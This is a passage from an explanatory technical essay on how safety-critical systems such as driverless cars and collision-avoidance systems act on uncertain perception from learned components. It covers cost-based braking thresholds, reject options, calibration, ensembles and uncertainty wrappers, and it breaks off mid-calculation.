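# Acting on Uncertain Perception in Safety-Critical Systems, and How Far to Trust Learned Components

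## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Safety-critical systems are machines, such as cars, aircraft, trains and surgical robots, whose misbehaviour can kill or injure people. For most of their history, engineers wrote explicit step-by-step rules for how these machines should interpret sensor data. Many now also use learned components, whose behaviour is fitted to training data, because nobody has found a way to write rules that reliably identify a pedestrian in a camera image. A learned component is sometimes wrong, but it can also output an estimate of how likely each of its answers is to be wrong. A designer then has to decide how the machine should use that estimate, and an assessor has to decide how far to trust it.

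A car is driving through a town at 50 km/h. Its camera software detects a shape at the edge of the lane ahead and assigns a 5% chance that it is a person. A bin or a shadow is much more likely. Should the car act on information that uncertain?

### Two opposite meanings of "acting"

The question can't be answered as it stands, because "act" can mean two things here. The car can carry on with its task, driving past at 50 km/h although its perception has not ruled out a person. Or it can take protective action, such as braking, to prevent harm in case the danger is real, although it probably isn't. When uncertainty is high, carrying on is reckless, while braking is cautious, perhaps too cautious for anyone to be willing to ride in the car.

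Suppose a specification requires the car to "act only when at least 99% sure". If "act" means carrying on, the car slows down for the shape, because it is only 95% sure that the lane edge is free of people. If "act" means braking, the car passes the shape at full speed, and would do so even if the camera software reported a 98% chance of a person.

Stated uncertainty is the probability, reported during operation, that a particular output is wrong in a particular way. Suppose the software assigns a 5% probability that a shape is a person. If it outputs "no person", its stated uncertainty is 5%, the probability that it has missed someone. If it outputs "person", its stated uncertainty is 95%, the probability that it has raised a false alarm. Missing a person is worse than braking for a false alarm, so a 5% chance that someone is there may be ample reason to brake. How low that chance can go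 before braking stops being worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### From the camera to the brakes

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, divide an automated driving system into perception of the surroundings and the vehicle's own state, planning of its actions, and control, which carries out the plan. Perception produces a model of the world for planning to use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, split this model in two. The local model records the current road layout and signals around the car, and the positions and probable intentions of other road users. The domain model describes how such things behave, from tyre friction to human reaction times, and the system uses it to predict how the local model will change over the next few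 seconds.

In the example, the camera delivers a grid of pixel values. Perception turns some of them into an entry in the local model for a stationary object, with its distance ahead in metres and a 5% probability of being a person. The domain model supplies the fact that a person, unlike a bin, may step into the road. The planner compares driving on with slowing down, and control turns the choice into brake pressure.

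The 5% may never reach the planner. Czarnecki and Salay note that a perception algorithm may compute a probability for each possible state of the world or only a single best estimate. If it outputs only "bin", the planner receives no information that would call for caution. Designers must then rely on general knowledge, such as how often the software labelled a person as a bin in tests, but that average is little help in judging this shape in this light.

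Learned components are most firmly established in perception. No single pixel shows that something is a pedestrian, and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes the concept as emergent when one starts from pixel values. A laser scanner can detect an object without being trained on examples, but it does not identify what the object is. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal cannot distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for every object it sensed would be of little use.

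Learning has also spread from perception to the later stages of driving systems. In the older modular design, engineers built perception, prediction, planning and control as separate subsystems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that train across these boundaries, so that perception learns whatever helps the final driving plan. It finds that many influential "end-to-end" systems still keep structured, readable representations between camera images and steering, including maps of occupied space and descriptions of individual objects. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's own account, describes such a system. Learned parts fuse the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory, while explicit objects and road elements remain available and a separate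 onboard layer checks each trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds Waymo's approach similar to those Tesla and Wayve describe for their own cars.

The surviving structure matters because a stated uncertainty must refer to something, as the label "5% person" refers to an object. A network that maps pixels directly to a steering angle could give an uncertainty for the angle, but its designers would struggle to tell whether it also represented uncertainty about a person.

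### Failure without a broken part

Safety engineers use several everyday words in narrow senses. Bloomfield and Rushby define a failure as a departure from a system's specified or implicitly expected behaviour. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a design mistake or a dead subsystem. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. If the camera software misses a person at the lane edge, the car has met a hazard even if the person stays on the pavement and nobody is hurt.

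A perception system can miss a person even when every part of the camera works as built, which does not fit the older view that things go wrong because something breaks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for approving driverless vehicles, ties "failure" to a fault. It therefore covers false and missed detections under "operational safety", alongside fog, low sun and foreseeable misuse, as hazards that arise without any system fault. (These are the 2022 wordings. The Commission amended the rules in March 2026, and Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces a recital explaining that several definitions had to change to fit the UN's evolving framework.) For a learned component, it is more useful to count such errors as failures too, since most of its mistakes involve no broken part.

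The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system. Lawyers and engineers usually call it the "operational design domain", or ODD. The 2022 regulation requires a driverless car to recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, type of road and geographical area, and to detect when it is about to leave its operating domain.

A fallback is what the system does when it will not use a perception output. It may stop, hand over to a person, or replace the doubtful value with the worst case. Braking for the shape at the lane edge is a protective action if the car brakes because of the 5%, but a fallback if it brakes because it has discarded the camera's output. Availability is the share of time, or of demands, in which the system performs its intended service. Unneeded braking and trips cut short at the kerb both lower it.

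### Noise and inexperience

The software may be unsure about the shape because the image contains too little information. If the person is 80 metres away, half hidden by a parked van, in the rain, even a perfect observer looking at the same pixels would hesitate. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The software may also be unsure because it lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. For example, the image might be sharp, but the figure is wearing a carnival costume unlike anything in the training data.

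In practice, the two can be told apart by whether more training data reduces them. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that more training examples of the same sort reduce epistemic uncertainty but leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. Extra measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty because they change the problem. For example, a radar return may resolve an ambiguity in a rainy image. But some aleatoric uncertainty is about the future, and no sensor will remove it. In experiments in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned driving system's uncertainty about its speed appeared highest around traffic signals and other road users who moved unpredictably. The paper interprets this, at least in part, as uncertainty that more driving demonstrations would not remove.

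Whether waiting helps the car approaching the shape depends on the source of its uncertainty. Uncertainty from distance or occlusion usually falls as the car gets closer, so slowing down improves both information and safety, but uncertainty from inexperience may not fall at all. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing in front of a system whose training categories did not include dogs. Such a system cannot classify the dog correctly at any distance, and they advise against relying on a better estimate later when responding to novelty.

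Real conditions mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Fog scatters the light that reaches the camera, and it may also be rare in the training data. Czarnecki and Salay list seven factors behind perceptual uncertainty, and several of them belong to neither the scene nor the trained model. For example, people may disagree about what counts as a pedestrian, labellers may have made mistakes, or a sensor may have slipped out of alignment since training. Uncertainty also arises when a component is used outside its intended scope. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant for German traffic signs, which leaves that scope if the car crosses into France or Germany redesigns its stop sign. A network may not assign high uncertainty to an unfamiliar input. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks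 can be wrong with high confidence, so one might give the costumed figure only a 0.1% probability of being a person.

### What the number promises

"A 5% chance" sounds like a best guess. Safety engineering often asks for something stricter. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, define certainty as a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, where current knowledge justifies the bound at a given level of confidence. Uncertainty is the remainder:

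$$u = 1 - p_{\text{low}}$$

Say that engineers check 100 outputs made in similar conditions and find every one correct. The observed error rate is zero, but the uncertainty is not. A component that errs 3% of the time would still pass such a test about once in twenty attempts, so at 95% confidence the engineers can claim an uncertainty of 3% and no lower. If they want 99.9% confidence from the same 100 outputs, the figure rises to 6.7%. With 1,000 correct outputs it drops to 0.3% at 95% confidence. The component is the same in all three cases, and only the evidence and the demanded confidence have changed. (The sums assume that the checked outputs are independent and resemble the ones the car will meet, which is a lot to assume.)

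This definition distinguishes uncertainty from failure probability. Groß and colleagues point out that 100% uncertainty means knowing nothing about whether the output is wrong, whereas a 100% failure probability means that it certainly is. The bound also differs from a calibrated estimate, in which stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated component labels outputs 5% uncertain, 5% of them turn out wrong. If the 5% is an upper bound, fewer than 5% should usually turn out wrong, because the bound is deliberately conservative. Anyone given a figure of 5% needs to know which kind it is, since a designer weighing the consequences of braking against those of a collision needs the calibrated figure, while one who must promise a maximum error rate needs the bound.

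Groß and colleagues also tie the uncertainty figure to one dangerous kind of error. In their example, a car follows another closely, and a learned component estimates how well the leader's tyres grip the road. The follower subtracts the leader's braking distance when calculating a safe gap. If grip limits the braking, that distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is the leader's speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 90 km/h, an estimate of 0.5 when the true value is 0.8 gives a braking distance of 64 metres instead of 40, so the follower drives 24 metres too close. An estimate that is too high only makes the gap longer than necessary. The relevant uncertainty is therefore the probability that the estimate is too low, and the worst-case fallback is to assume the highest grip the leader could have, which lets the car keep driving with a longer gap.

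### When stopping is safe

Stopping works as a fallback on railways, though people tend to assume it always works. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that fails and comes to a halt. On open track, the signalling keeps other trains away, and the passengers lose time.

An aircraft on approach has no such state. Aviation regulators therefore judge the most serious failures by whether they would prevent "continued safe flight and landing", a phrase Bloomfield and Rushby quote. If a camera system's estimate of the runway's position becomes too uncertain, the fallback is to go around, which means climbing away and either trying again or diverting. This gives more time, but the aircraft is still moving, burning fuel and in need of a landing. The fallback is only as good as whatever the crew or the autopilot will use on the next attempt.

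The car falls somewhere between, and exactly where can change within a few metres. The 2022 EU rules require a driverless car that gives up its task to slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking traffic and road layout into account. Finding that place itself requires perception. The car must also aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² unless something has failed severely. At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes 24 metres. If confidence in the car's perception drops too low 10 metres before a junction and the car brakes at once, it stops 14 metres into the junction, across the path of crossing traffic. Braking twice as hard still leaves it about 2 metres over the line. Driving through the junction and stopping beyond it may well be safer, but the car would have to rely on the doubtful perception for several more seconds.

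Regulators have not fully settled this. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Two months earlier, the engineering society SAE had proposed a change to the reporting annex, in a document listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). SAE argued that the text neither required manufacturers to report a car that reached its fallback state in an unsafe stopping place nor defined such a place.

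### The designer's tasks

The designer of the car in the example therefore has to settle several things, roughly in this order. The designer first sets the probability of a person at which the car takes protective action, separately from the level of uncertainty at which it may carry on. The designer then establishes where the probability estimate comes from, and whether 5% means 5% in rain, at night and in front of things the software has never seen. The next step is to choose a response that the setting allows, which near a junction may be neither braking to a halt nor driving on unchanged, and to measure how much the caution reduces the car's availability. The last step is the safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough for its stated use. It has to set the assurance credit for the learned component, meaning how reliable the component may be assumed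 to be. Some assessors would grant almost none, and a designer who faces them needs other parts of the car to keep it safe when the camera software is wrong.

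## At what probability a system should take protective action

Let $p$ be the probability that the shape at the edge of the lane is a person, which was 5% in the earlier example. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the harm from driving past at full speed if it is a person, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the harm from braking if it is a bin.

### Braking or carrying on

If the car carries on, its average cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. If it brakes, and braking always prevents the collision, its average cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Braking is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

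$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad hitting a pedestrian is relative to stopping needlessly. The designer has to say how many needless stops are as bad as hitting one pedestrian, but doesn't need to put a price on a life. If the answer is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The shape with a 5% chance of being a pedestrian is at about fifty times that threshold, and the car should brake even for a shape that is 99.8% likely to be a bin.

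Needless stops can also hurt people. Suppose that one does 1 unit of harm on an empty road, but that in dense traffic one stop in twenty causes a rear-end crash that does another 380 units. The average needless stop in traffic then does 20 units of harm, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 50 and the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2%. (A justified stop can cause a rear-end crash too, but counting those crashes only raises the threshold from 1.96% to 2.00%.) A 1% chance of a person therefore justifies braking on the empty road but not in traffic, so no single threshold is right for both roads.

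The formula also assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a fraction $e$, $e\,C_{\text{miss}}$ replaces $C_{\text{miss}}$ in the denominator. With a ratio of 50 and braking that prevents half the harm, the threshold rises to 3.8%. If braking would come too late to help at all, no probability justifies it.

### A third action

The car could also slow down. With the same ratio of 1,000, suppose slowing is a tenth as bad as a needless stop and leaves a tenth of the expected harm, because a slower car is easier to stop and hits less hard. The average losses are then $1000p$ for carrying on, $0.1 + 100p$ for slowing and $1 - p$ for braking.

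| Probability of a person | Carry on | Slow down | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | **0.05** | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | **0.20** | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | **0.60** | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50.00 | 5.10 | **0.95** |

Slowing has a lower expected loss than carrying on once $p$ exceeds about 0.011%, where $1000p = 0.1 + 100p$. Braking has a lower expected loss than slowing once $p$ exceeds about 0.89%, where $0.1 + 100p = 1 - p$. When the car could only carry on or brake, it had to stop for anything above 0.1%. Adding the option to slow makes it cautious at a much lower probability, but it stops only at about nine times the old threshold and keeps moving towards its destination in between. If most doubtful shapes fall between the two new thresholds, the car will sometimes slow down instead of repeatedly stopping.

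An intermediate action such as slowing is useful only if its expected loss is sometimes lower than that of both carrying on and braking. Slowing helps most at the old 0.1% threshold, where carrying on and braking each have an expected loss of about 1. For slowing to do better there, the loss from slowing needlessly, as a fraction of the loss from a needless stop, plus the fraction of harm that slowing leaves must be less than about 1. If those fractions are 60% and 50%, slowing is never the best choice.

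### Declining to answer

Engineers worked out a similar rule for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated worn print and noisy equipment as a problem of statistical decision. The machine could name a character or reject it, and the designer assigned costs to the consequences in advance and minimised the expected total. Chow extended the analysis in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a more recent treatment, states the resulting rule: abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. Dalitz gives the version with probabilities, in which the machine rejects an input $x$ when

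$$P(\omega_i \mid x) < 1 - t \quad \text{for every class } \omega_i$$

That is, it rejects when even its best answer has an uncertainty above $t$. If all errors cause the same loss, the best $t$ is the loss from rejecting divided by the loss from an error. The denominator is not a sum this time, because a rejection causes the same loss whether or not the answer would have been right.

Raising $t$ reduces rejections and increases errors, and Chow showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate at each threshold. If the machine stops rejecting an input as $t$ passes 5%, its answer for that input has a 5% chance of being wrong. So if raising $t$ from 4% to 6% means accepting an extra 1% of all inputs, the overall error rate rises by about 0.05 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require labelled answers, but the machine's probabilities must be accurate.

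For a vehicle, rejecting an output means using the fallback, so $t$ depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose that relying on a wrong "no person" carries a loss of 1,000. If the car can stop on a quiet street with a loss of 1, it should reject any output more than 0.1% uncertain. If stopping would leave it across a busy junction, with a loss of 200, it should keep using the output until the uncertainty reaches 20%. A poor fallback therefore justifies relying on perception that would be unacceptable elsewhere. The camera is no more reliable at the junction, so the better remedy is usually to improve the fallback, or to start slowing before the junction, while the car can still stop with little loss.

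### Looking again

So far the car has decided once, from one image. But a car doing 50 km/h needs 24 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so if the shape is 60 metres ahead, the car has about 2.6 seconds to collect more images and still brake comfortably. Braking immediately at a probability of 5% has an average loss of 0.95, and the car could avoid nearly all of it if the next images showed a bin.

How much a second look is worth depends on whether it can change the decision. Suppose it correctly clears 90% of harmless shapes but also clears 1% of people by mistake. After an all-clear, the 5% falls to 0.058%, below the 0.1% threshold, and the car can drive on. The average cost drops from 0.95 to about 0.6, including the people missed. If the second look clears 2% of people instead, an all-clear only brings the probability down to 0.12%. The car should then brake whatever the second look finds, so there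 was no point in waiting for it. (These figures leave out the option of slowing, which would usually be the sensible thing to do while looking.)

Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022), in *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a procedure in which a vehicle checks its path with one perception component after another until a deadline. If any component reports a hazard, the vehicle stops as fast as it safely can. If a component reports "clear", it also gives an uncertainty, which the vehicle multiplies into a running product. Once the product falls below a set threshold, the vehicle carries on. If the deadline arrives first, an emergency handler takes over.

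In an example from Baruah and colleagues, three components take 2, 3 and 4 units of time and guarantee uncertainties of at most $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. To guarantee a total uncertainty of at most $10^{-8}$, the vehicle can plan to run the first and third, which takes 6 units. But if the first returns $10^{-4}$, which is better than its guarantee, the vehicle can reach $10^{-8}$ by running the second instead of the third, and the check ends after 5 units. Baruah and colleagues choose the order so that the vehicle always meets the deadline and usually finishes early.

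The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that the components make independent mistakes, which isn't true of two cameras in the same fog. The stopping rule also increases false alarms, since one "hazard" report is enough to stop the vehicle and every extra component adds false alarms of its own.

### Beliefs about where the other aircraft is

Deciding when to stop looking is harder if the situation changes between looks. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-developed example. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if a collision threatens. It projects both aircraft forward, essentially in straight lines, and uses many hand-written rules to handle sensor noise and unexpected pilot behavior. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) instead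 derives the decisions from probabilities and penalties for bad outcomes.

Their framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a world with a true state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft, which the system cannot see directly. The system keeps a belief $b$, which is a probability for each possible state. After taking action $a$ and receiving measurement $o$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

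$$b'(s') \propto O(s', o) \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

The sum moves the old belief forward in time, using the probability $T$ that state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states in which the new measurement was likely.

An exact solution is usually infeasible to compute, so they used an approximation. For each state and action, they computed $J(s,a)$, the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best decisions afterwards. They did this with dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. In flight, the system picks the action with the lowest $\sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a)$, where $b(s)$ is the probability it assigns to state $s$.

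Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos reject the simpler method of acting as if the most likely state were true. They consider it too optimistic, because the system ignores the danger altogether even when "safe" is only slightly more likely than "unsafe". A car that receives only the label "bin" has the same problem, since it can't account for the chance that the object is something else. The approximation they use instead assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, so it gives no value to an action taken to get a better view, such as a car edging forward to see past a van.

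Because $J$ includes later decisions, it accounts for the value of waiting. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, criticise methods that alert whenever the probability of a conflict passes a fixed threshold, because they ignore the possible benefit of delaying. When both aircraft are level at almost the same height, the optimised system delays its alert at first, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up higher and an early "climb" might need reversing. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. In a simplified model where pilots always take five seconds to respond, the system also stays silent during the last five seconds, when an alert could no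 longer help.

In one simulated encounter from the 2011 work, a near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) had a cost of 1 and an alert had a cost of 0.01. Fifteen seconds into the encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for telling the pilot to descend, 0.013 for staying silent and 0.020 for telling the pilot to climb. The system therefore told the pilot to descend, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart. In the same encounter, TCAS first told the pilot to climb, then reversed the instruction ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart. The sensors in this test were perfect, so the only uncertainty was where the aircraft would go next.

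In a million such encounters, the optimised system had 3 near collisions and TCAS had 169. The optimised system also alerted less often (690,406 times against 994,317). That comparison favours the optimised system, because the simulated aircraft moved according to the same model used to optimise it. The 2012 results are more informative because they draw on recorded radar data and several separate models of air traffic. In those results, collision risk was 47% lower, with 40% fewer alerts. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, however, the new system gave 38% more alerts than TCAS, because its model did not include such approaches. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a project page from a computing centre, lists versions of the system for airliners, drones and helicopters.

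Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily". Their two papers use alert costs of 0.01 and 0.001, which would mean thresholds of 1% and 0.1% if the system made a single decision and an alert were sure to work. In practice, the developers worked partly backwards from results, trying different costs, looking at the near collisions and alerts that followed, and adjusting. The 2012 team went through six rounds of testing and tuning with experts. A car designer would probably have to do the same, since many people can look at two simulated cars and say which one drives unacceptably, but few can say offhand how many needless stops equal one injured pedestrian.

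### When an average is the wrong guide

All this assumes that $p$ is accurate, which it may not be. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an advantage over Chow's rule on satellite and aerial images.

For the car, underestimating the probability is more serious than overestimating it. In the two-action example with its 0.1% threshold, if the software reports 0.05% when the true probability is 0.5%, the car drives on at an average cost of 5, when braking would have cost about 1. If it reports 0.5% when the true probability is 0.05%, the car brakes at a cost of about 1, when driving on would have cost 0.5. The tenfold underestimate adds about eight times as much avoidable cost as the tenfold overestimate. A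 designer who doubts the reported figure therefore has reason to use a value from the high end of the plausible range. The decision is still based on expected cost, but with a more pessimistic $p$.

Another objection is that expected cost adds up everyone's losses without regard to who bears them. The passengers save time while the pedestrian bears the risk. In the traffic example, the threshold rose from 0.1% to 2% because drivers behind were following too closely, so the pedestrian had to accept up to twenty times the risk. A designer who finds this unfair can raise $C_{\text{miss}}$, but no fixed value guarantees a limit on the pedestrian's risk, since a high enough cost of stopping will always outweigh it. A ceiling on the risk to any one person would guarantee a limit, and the designer could then minimise expected cost within it. Chow's 1957 paper contained a constrained problem of this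 type, in which the designer minimises errors at a fixed rejection rate, whereas here the designer would minimise rejections at a fixed error rate.

The more radical alternative is to ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This works well when the range of possibilities is limited and caution has few drawbacks. In Groß and colleagues' example of one car following another, assuming that the leader has the best possible grip only requires a longer gap. Applied to the shape at the lane edge, the same principle means braking for everything that isn't certain to be harmless, so the car would hardly move. Designers can avoid this by excluding far-fetched possibilities, but to decide which ones are far-fetched, they need roughly the probabilities they were trying to do without.

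The worst-case rule also doesn't reliably protect third parties. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe collision-avoidance systems that alert if any possible manoeuvre could lead to a near collision. The frequent alerts can send the aircraft into the path of a third one and teach pilots to disregard the system. Even with TCAS, which doesn't use the worst-case method, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that in some situations more than 80% of alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the third party is the driver behind. If the rule takes both the pedestrian and that driver into account, it no longer has an obvious safe action, and if it considers only the pedestrian, it ignores the risk to the driver.

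Expected cost seems the better starting point, with a pessimistic value of $p$ where there is little evidence and a limit on the risk to individuals. The worst-case rule is best kept for quantities like tyre grip, where being too cautious does little harm.

### Does using uncertainty improve the outcome?

A sound rule can still perform poorly in a real system. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether passing uncertainty from a learned component to the next stage improved the final result, both in a driving system and in one that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway.

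The driving system had a learned component that predicted the nearest road user's path, followed by a planner and a controller. The researchers tried two measures of uncertainty. "Path spread" was how widely the predictor scattered its most likely path, and "manoeuvre doubt" was how evenly it divided its probability between manoeuvres. They also tried two planners that responded to uncertainty. As uncertainty rose, the avoiding planner gave more weight to collisions, while the lane-keeping planner shifted its priorities towards staying in lane. They scored 12,452 recorded situations on overall driving quality and on the closest distance to any other road user. The table gives penalty scores relative to a system that knew the other road user's future, multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

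| Design | Overall cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty used | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Avoiding, path spread | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Avoiding, manoeuvre doubt | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Lane-keeping, path spread | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Lane-keeping, manoeuvre doubt | −0.19 | 8.28 |

With the avoiding planner, the results depended on the uncertainty measure. Path spread improved overall driving and barely affected safety, while manoeuvre doubt gave the best safety result and the worst overall driving. With the lane-keeping planner, swapping the measures made little difference. Both versions drove well overall but passed closer to other road users than the system that used no uncertainty. This may be partly because the planner's formula multiplies the collision term by the uncertainty. When the predictor is completely certain, the planner therefore gives collisions no weight, which is undesirable.

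The differences are also small. If the distances are in metres, as elsewhere in the paper, the best design kept only about 3 centimetres further away on average than the one without uncertainty. Most recorded situations were probably not very dangerous, so the average is a poor guide to the few that were.

Deglurkar and colleagues also fed the predictor false readings of the other road user's latest acceleration and steering. For overall driving, both lane-keeping designs stayed within the cost limit across the whole range of errors, while the system without uncertainty did so across 9% of it. For safety, neither lane-keeping design stayed within the limit at any point in the range.

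The runway system used a learned detector to find vehicles in images from a Boeing aircraft's camera and give each detection a confidence score. A tracker then combined the detections over time. In 12 landing scenarios, the researchers compared a tracker that ignored the scores with three that used them. The simplest of the three used each score as given, and its miss rate was 0.286, compared with 0.217 for the tracker that ignored the scores. The best of the three, which looked up recent scores in a record of past data, lowered the miss rate to 0.204 but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.048 to 0.079.

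By the expected-cost rule, that exchange is worthwhile if a missed vehicle is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. On a runway, a miss is surely that much worse, unless false alarms are so frequent that pilots start ignoring them. But with only 12 scenarios, a difference of 0.013 in the miss rate could easily be due to chance.

The benefit of a better uncertainty estimate also depended on the tracker. When the detector's scores were poorly calibrated, the simplest tracker's errors rose sharply, while the two trackers that used a history of scores were much less affected. A team using the simplest tracker would gain a lot by improving the detector's calibration, but might gain as much by replacing the tracker.

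In both tests, the system's decisions had no effect on what it observed next. The study therefore can't show what a car gains by slowing down for a better view, which may be one of the main benefits of estimating uncertainty.

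## Where the uncertainty figure comes from and how to check it

The braking thresholds above assume that the 5% is already known. In a real car, software has to produce it, and engineers have four main ways to do this. They can use the probability reported by the network that labelled the shape, compare several networks, or look up how often the network failed in similar conditions. They can also replace the single figure with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. These methods differ mostly in what engineers can guarantee about the result.

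### The network's own score

A network that sorts shapes into classes ends with one raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the only classes are "bin" and "person", with raw scores of 5 and 2. The probability of a person is then $1/(1+e^3)$, or 4.7%. This source of the figure takes the least extra computation, because the network computes the probability anyway.

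Nothing guarantees that 4.7% of such shapes are people. Training pushes the network to give the labelled answer a high probability, and a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still improve its training result by making its probabilities more extreme. The score is still useful for ranking, since Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that correct answers tend to have a higher top probability than wrong answers or answers about unfamiliar inputs. But a braking threshold also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. If every probability of a person were ten times too low, the ranking would still be correct, but the car could fail to brake for people.

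The usual repair is temperature scaling. Engineers divide every raw score by a constant $T$, which they choose using labelled examples that the network did not train on. With $T=2$, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 3 to 1.5, and the 4.7% becomes 18%. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the frequency observed at that score, and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Engineers fit both corrections to one data set. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) warned in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* that the calibration no longer holds on inputs unlike that set.

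### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. In operation, the system runs them all and averages their probabilities. If four networks estimate the chance of a person at 1%, 1%, 2% and 16%, the average is 5%, the same as if all four had estimated 5%. But the two cases call for different reactions. Agreement on 5% suggests that the image is ambiguous, while a wide spread suggests that the answer depends on chance differences in training, a sign that the networks were trained on too few similar examples.

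The spread can therefore serve as an uncertainty figure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) used four networks to draw boxes around cars in laser scans. One of the paper's two measures is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes, so it is zero when all the boxes coincide.

An ensemble comes with no guarantee either. It relies on the networks disagreeing where training data is sparse, but they all trained on the same data and can make the same mistake. Four networks trained without examples of carnival costumes may all classify one as a bin. Computing time and memory also grow in proportion to the number of networks.

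In 2020, Arnez and colleagues thought the evidence favoured ensembles as the new standard method, but recent results are less favourable. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that when conditions changed severely, an ensemble still ranked its errors correctly but understated their size. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues tested six-member ensembles for 3D object detection. With cameras, the average gap between stated confidence and actual precision was 9.1 percentage points, against 8.6 for a single uncorrected network. They attribute this to the step that merges the members' boxes, which tends to group nearby objects together.

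### A wrapper around the network

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the network alone and estimates its reliability from outside. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how to build one:

1. Engineers list conditions that could affect the network, such as distance, rain or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each during operation.
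2. They run the network on labelled examples and grow a decision tree, which splits the examples by one condition at a time. Each final group, or leaf, collects cases with similar error rates.
3. They run the network on fresh examples that represent the operating domain, count the errors in each leaf, and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
4. In operation, the wrapper measures the conditions, follows the tree to a leaf and reports that leaf's bound. It combines this with the probability that the car has left the operating domain, which it might judge from GPS coordinates.

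The result is an upper bound of the kind that Groß and colleagues call for, and it doesn't depend on the network's opinion of itself. Take a leaf for dry daylight and distances under 15 metres, in which the network made no errors in 3,000 test cases. The same calculation as for the 100 correct outputs earlier, solving $(1-u)^{3000} = 0.05$, gives the bound at 95% confidence:

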